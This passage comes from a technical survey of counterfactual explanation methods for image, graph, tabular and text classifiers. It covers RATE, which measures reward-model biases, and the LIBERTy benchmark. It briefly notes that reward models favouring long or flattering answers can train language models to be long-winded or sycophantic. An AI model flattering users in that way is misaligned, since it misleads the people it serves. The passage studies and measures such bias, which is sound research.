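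Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) report a similar mismatch in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Training networks to ignore distracting parts of an image improved their accuracy on shifted data, but the improvement was not strongly related to whether the heat maps moved to the regions experts had marked.

The 2026 comparison gives another reason for caution. On the ordinary hair-colour network, SCE's non-adversarial flip rate was more than three times that of ACE, but its gain was only 3.5 percentage points higher. For the linear classifier on the Square data, the version of DiDAE with the lower flip rate had the higher gain. Gain also depends on the teacher, because the teacher determines which edits keep their original label.

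A repair test therefore needs a control like the one by Shrestha and colleagues. The researcher can retrain a second copy of the classifier with the same number of images, but edit a factor that is irrelevant according to the explanation. The explanation gains support if editing the reported factor brings a clearly larger improvement, and if sweeping that factor affects the repaired classifier's output less than it affected the original's. Even then, the evidence concerns a change between two classifiers, because retraining can alter other dependences too. A failed repair does not refute the explanation, because the classifier may have switched to another shortcut or relied on two from the beginning.

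| Test | Failure it can detect | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction check | The generator loses something that the classifier uses | Mixed factors, aspects absent from the test images, outputs preserved by faint patterns |
| Factor removal | A reported factor has little effect, or an unreported one has a large effect | Redundant aspects, details that the generator omits, reactions to unnatural images |
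| Planted truth | The method misses or merges known dependences | Dependences unlike the planted ones |
| Non-adversarial flip rate | Edits exploit quirks of one network | Quirks that the copy shares, dependences that it did not learn |
| Repair with a control | Removing a reported shortcut helps no more than an arbitrary change | Side effects of retraining, additional shortcuts |

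## Applying the approach to text, graphs and tables

Latent sweeps suit images because a pixel can become slightly darker, which lets the classifier's gradient guide the generator's training, and because a person can compare ten versions of a digit at a glance. Text and graphs are discrete, since a word or a chemical bond is either present or absent. If a text decoder gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "great" 0.4, and outputs the likelier word, raising the probability of "great" to 0.41 changes neither the text nor the classifier's output, so training has no gradient to follow. Sweeps of text are also harder to read, because someone comparing ten versions of a 300-word letter has to look for the differences line by line.

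Tables often mix numbers with discrete categories. Their columns may already have names, so a learned factor that combines income with age can be harder to understand than the two original columns.

### Graphs

A graph neural network classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, or individual nodes within a graph. Its input is an adjacency matrix, which records which nodes are connected, and a table of node attributes, such as the type of each atom. *OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) adapted the information-flow objective to these classifiers. Its encoder gives each node a code of 16 numbers, three of which are causal factors. The decoder scores every possible edge using the codes of the two nodes it would connect. These scores change smoothly with the codes, which avoids the problem of discrete edges, but training still requires the classifier's gradient.

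The decoder generates only the edges. The node attributes go directly to the classifier and also into the encoder, so they influence both the factors and the output. Information flow therefore no longer equals mutual information. Suppose half of all molecules contain nitrogen, these always have a ring, the others never do, and the classifier responds only to nitrogen. Observing a factor that controls the ring reveals the class, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats, but adding or removing the ring has no effect. Lin and colleagues correct for this with Pearl's backdoor adjustment:

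P(y | do(Z_c)) = Σ_X P(y | Z_c, X) P(X),

where Z_c stands for the causal factors and X for the node attributes. The formula combines each setting of the factors with attributes from the whole dataset. With or without the ring, half of these attribute tables contain nitrogen, so the class probability is one half and the information flow is zero.

With the published settings, one estimate uses 25,000 generated graphs, ten times the number of samples needed in the digit experiments. Combining the attributes of one molecule with the bonds of another can also produce impossible molecules, such as one in which a hydrogen atom has three bonds. The classifier's output for these may be arbitrary.

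The explanation is a subgraph instead of a sweep. The decoder turns the causal factors into a mask over the edges, and two further loss terms keep the subgraph small and the classifier's output close to the original. Lin and colleagues tested the factors by adding noise to them on a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The strongest noise in the causal factors lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93.5 to 82.6 per cent, while the same noise in the other factors lowered it only to 92.6 per cent. Training had therefore concentrated most of the influence in the causal factors, which are three coordinates per node. Like a heat map, the subgraph shows where the important bonds are but does not show an altered molecule. It also cannot reveal whether the classifier depends on atom types, because the generator never changes them.

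### Tables

A researcher can change one column of a loan application and query the classifier without using a generator. Searching a generator's latent space, as Joshi and colleagues do, helps keep the edited row plausible.

Some columns, such as age, should stay fixed if the aim is to advise the applicant. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) describes a solution by Pawelczyk and others that gives the decoder these columns separately from the code. The search changes only the code, so every suggestion for a 45-year-old applicant describes a 45-year-old. This helps the applicant but makes the suggestions less useful to an auditor, because a search that never changes age cannot show that the classifier depends on it.

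Zhang and colleagues use a diffusion model that works on the columns directly. At each denoising step, the classifier's gradient steers the row toward the target class. For numerical columns, a second term keeps the row close to the original. Categorical columns have no such gradient, and trying every combination quickly becomes impractical: five columns with eight options each have 32,768 combinations. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each category with a mixture of all the options, using a technique called Gumbel-softmax. If option i has probability π_i, its share of the mixture is

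exp((g_i + log π_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((g_j + log π_j) / τ),

where the g are random noise and τ is a temperature. Take probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and set the noise to zero. At τ = 1 the shares equal the probabilities, and at τ = 0.1 they are about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001, which is almost a single category. After the last step, the method selects the option with the largest share.

Mixtures provide a gradient, but a classifier trained on tenants and homeowners has never received an input that is 60 per cent tenant. A lower temperature makes the inputs more realistic, but small changes in the probabilities then have little effect on the mixture unless two options are almost tied. The approach also requires a differentiable classifier, which rules out the decision trees common in lending.

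Zhang and colleagues report competitive results on four datasets. The later benchmark by Furman and colleagues includes a variational autoencoder method but no diffusion method, so it cannot show which approach works better. Both approaches produce a separate edit for each row. GLOBE-CE, also in the benchmark, instead gives a global explanation by learning directions of change that apply across the dataset, similar to the global directions that Sobieski and Biecek found for faces.

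### Rewriting text with a language model

For text, a language model can produce the variations. The researcher names an attribute, such as positive sentiment, and asks the model to rewrite a passage with that attribute changed and everything else the same. The classifier then scores both versions, and the average difference in score over many passages estimates the causal concept effect.

Rewriting passages with a language model replaces learned, independent factors with concepts that a person has chosen. The text is fluent, and the researcher needs only query access to the classifier and doesn't have to train a generator or interpret an unnamed coordinate. But like other methods that start from named concepts, rewriting will not reveal unexpected shortcuts, and it has no noncausal factors to show what the classifier ignores. The language model may also change other parts of the passage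 even when told not to.

Even a perfect edit to a text changes its wording as well as the intended attribute. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer on 14.9 per cent of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing its meaning, the figure was 14.1 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant, so the 14.9 per cent figure alone is no evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

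Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. When they applied this test to an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant, while chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The test can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in the task of inferring people's occupations from their biographies. It works best with class probabilities, because a flip rate misses probability changes that leave the answer the same.

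### RATE: rewriting twice

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use these scores to train the language model. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, training can make the language model more long-winded or more flattering. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an attribute of a response, such as its length, changes the score when everything else stays the same.

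Rewriting has side effects. GPT-4o, the language model Reber and colleagues used, corrected typos even when asked to change only something else. They therefore rewrote each response twice, first to the opposite value of the attribute and then back, and compared the two rewrites. Both had their typos corrected because both had gone through GPT-4o.

Suppose a reward model starts each response at 5 points, adds 1 if the tone is friendly, and subtracts 2 if there are typos. In the dataset, the friendly responses have typos and the reserved ones do not. The rewriter always corrects typos.

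| Original response | Score | Score after one rewrite | Score after two rewrites | Effect of friendliness, original and first rewrite | Effect of friendliness, first and second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, with typos | 4 | 5 (reserved) | 6 (friendly) | 4 − 5 = −1 | 6 − 5 = +1 |
| Reserved, no typos | 5 | 6 (friendly) | 5 (reserved) | 6 − 5 = +1 | 6 − 5 = +1 |

Comparing the original friendly responses with the original reserved ones gives an effect of −1, as if friendliness lowered the score. If the two kinds of response are equally common, comparing originals with single rewrites gives an average of 0. Only the comparison between rewrites gives the correct answer, +1.

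The side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions of the rewrite. If making a response friendly also added a helpful sentence worth half a point, and making it reserved removed that sentence, the estimate would be +1.5. Reber and colleagues' proof also assumes that side effects add to the score without interacting with the attribute. If friendliness earned more points in clean text than in text full of typos, the method would measure the effect of friendliness in clean text only.

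Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not affect the score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words grew, the naive comparison and the single rewrite both suggested that starting with a vowel lowered the score, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. This confirms that typo corrections cancel, but changing the first word is an easy edit to reverse.

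Reber and colleagues also applied the method to several leading reward models of the time. The naive comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did, and they suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may come mainly from how researchers measured it. However, their assumption that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction probably fails for length, because shortening a response removes details that a later rewrite cannot recover, while lengthening it adds new material. The estimate may describe the effect of whatever the rewriter adds to make a text longer.

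More recent methods build on such rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises formatting, verbosity or tone in the preferred of two responses and measures how much its lead over the other changes. If no valid rewrite is available, it sets the sensitivity score to zero, so an untestable response looks the same as one that passed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first checks whether an attribute applies to a response and locates the relevant passage, which guides the rewriter toward a smaller edit.

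### LIBERTy: testing explanations against a known process

Double rewriting cancels some errors, but it does not show what a correct counterfactual would have been. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a benchmark in which this is known, because they defined the process that produces the texts. Each dataset has a structural causal model, which gives an equation for every concept in terms of the concepts that influence it and random noise. In the dataset about violence against nurses, for example, the department is

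D = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · R + 0.4 + noise,

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Here G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and R is a number from 0 to 3 that stands for race. With R = 0 and a noise value of 0.7, a man gets 1.6, which rounds to 2 (psychiatry), and a woman gets 1.1, which rounds to 1 (intensive care).

GPT-4o generates each text from all the concept values, a persona and a template drawn from realistic documents. To create the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept and recompute every concept that depends on it, while keeping the noise, persona and template the same. GPT-4o then writes the text again without random sampling. Changing the nurse's gender can therefore also change her department. The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs for the two texts. It is a total effect, which includes these dependent changes, whereas a latent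 sweep holds the other factors fixed.

The three datasets contain interviews with nurses, from which the model predicts no violence, verbal violence or physical violence; forum posts about symptoms of migraine, sinusitis or influenza; and personal statements by job applicants, which the model rates on three levels. Human readers found 94 per cent of the intended concept values across all the texts, but only 85 per cent in the personal statements, where some interventions may have left no trace in the text.

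Explanation methods use different scales, so Toker and colleagues introduced order-faithfulness, which compares only the order of the effects. Suppose three changes have these effects on the probability of physical violence:

| Concept changed | Reference effect | Effect according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| Department | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Age | +0.05 | +0.02 |

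The explanation correctly places gender above age and department above age, but wrongly places department above gender. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the score is 0.67. Multiplying all the explanation's numbers by ten would not change the score. With several classes, the metric makes the comparison for each class and averages the results. A random order without ties would score 0.5 on average. For single texts, the metric uses signed effects, so a change that lowers the probability by 0.40 ranks below one that raises it by 0.05, even though the first change matters more.

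Toker and colleagues explained five models: DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, all fine-tuned on the datasets, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The best methods used matching rather than generating text. Matching searches a pool of existing texts for similar ones that have the other value of the concept, then compares the model's outputs. The second column of the table gives the average distance from the reference effects, where 0 is perfect.

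| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness, all models | DeBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned network | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Matching with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Language-model rewrites | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The fine-tuned network used for matching was a DeBERTa model trained on the same task, so it closely resembled one of the models being explained. Its advantage over general sentence embeddings nearly disappeared when the model being explained was GPT-4o.

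Rewrites had done better than matching on an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, whose reference counterfactuals were restaurant reviews edited by people. Toker and colleagues argue that language models have an advantage on CEBaB because they edit as people do. LIBERTy favors matching, because the matched texts come from the same artificial process as the reference texts, while the rewriter has to guess that a nurse's gender affects her department. The wording of the prompt also affects how well rewrites score. Toker and colleagues describe a prompt that names which concepts may change as the best of four. In their results, however, a prompt that lists every concept and allows linked ones to change scored slightly better, though still well below the best matching method.

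The benchmark also measures how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that the two models without fine-tuning reacted less to race, gender and age, and suggest that developers had trained them to be less sensitive to these concepts. GPT-4o was an exception in the nurse interviews, where it responded more strongly to race than any other model (0.72, compared with 0.22 for Llama). Race influences the department in this dataset, and GPT-4o's score for department was 1.20, so much of its apparent response to race may come from the department. Separating the two effects would require texts in which race changes and the department stays the same.
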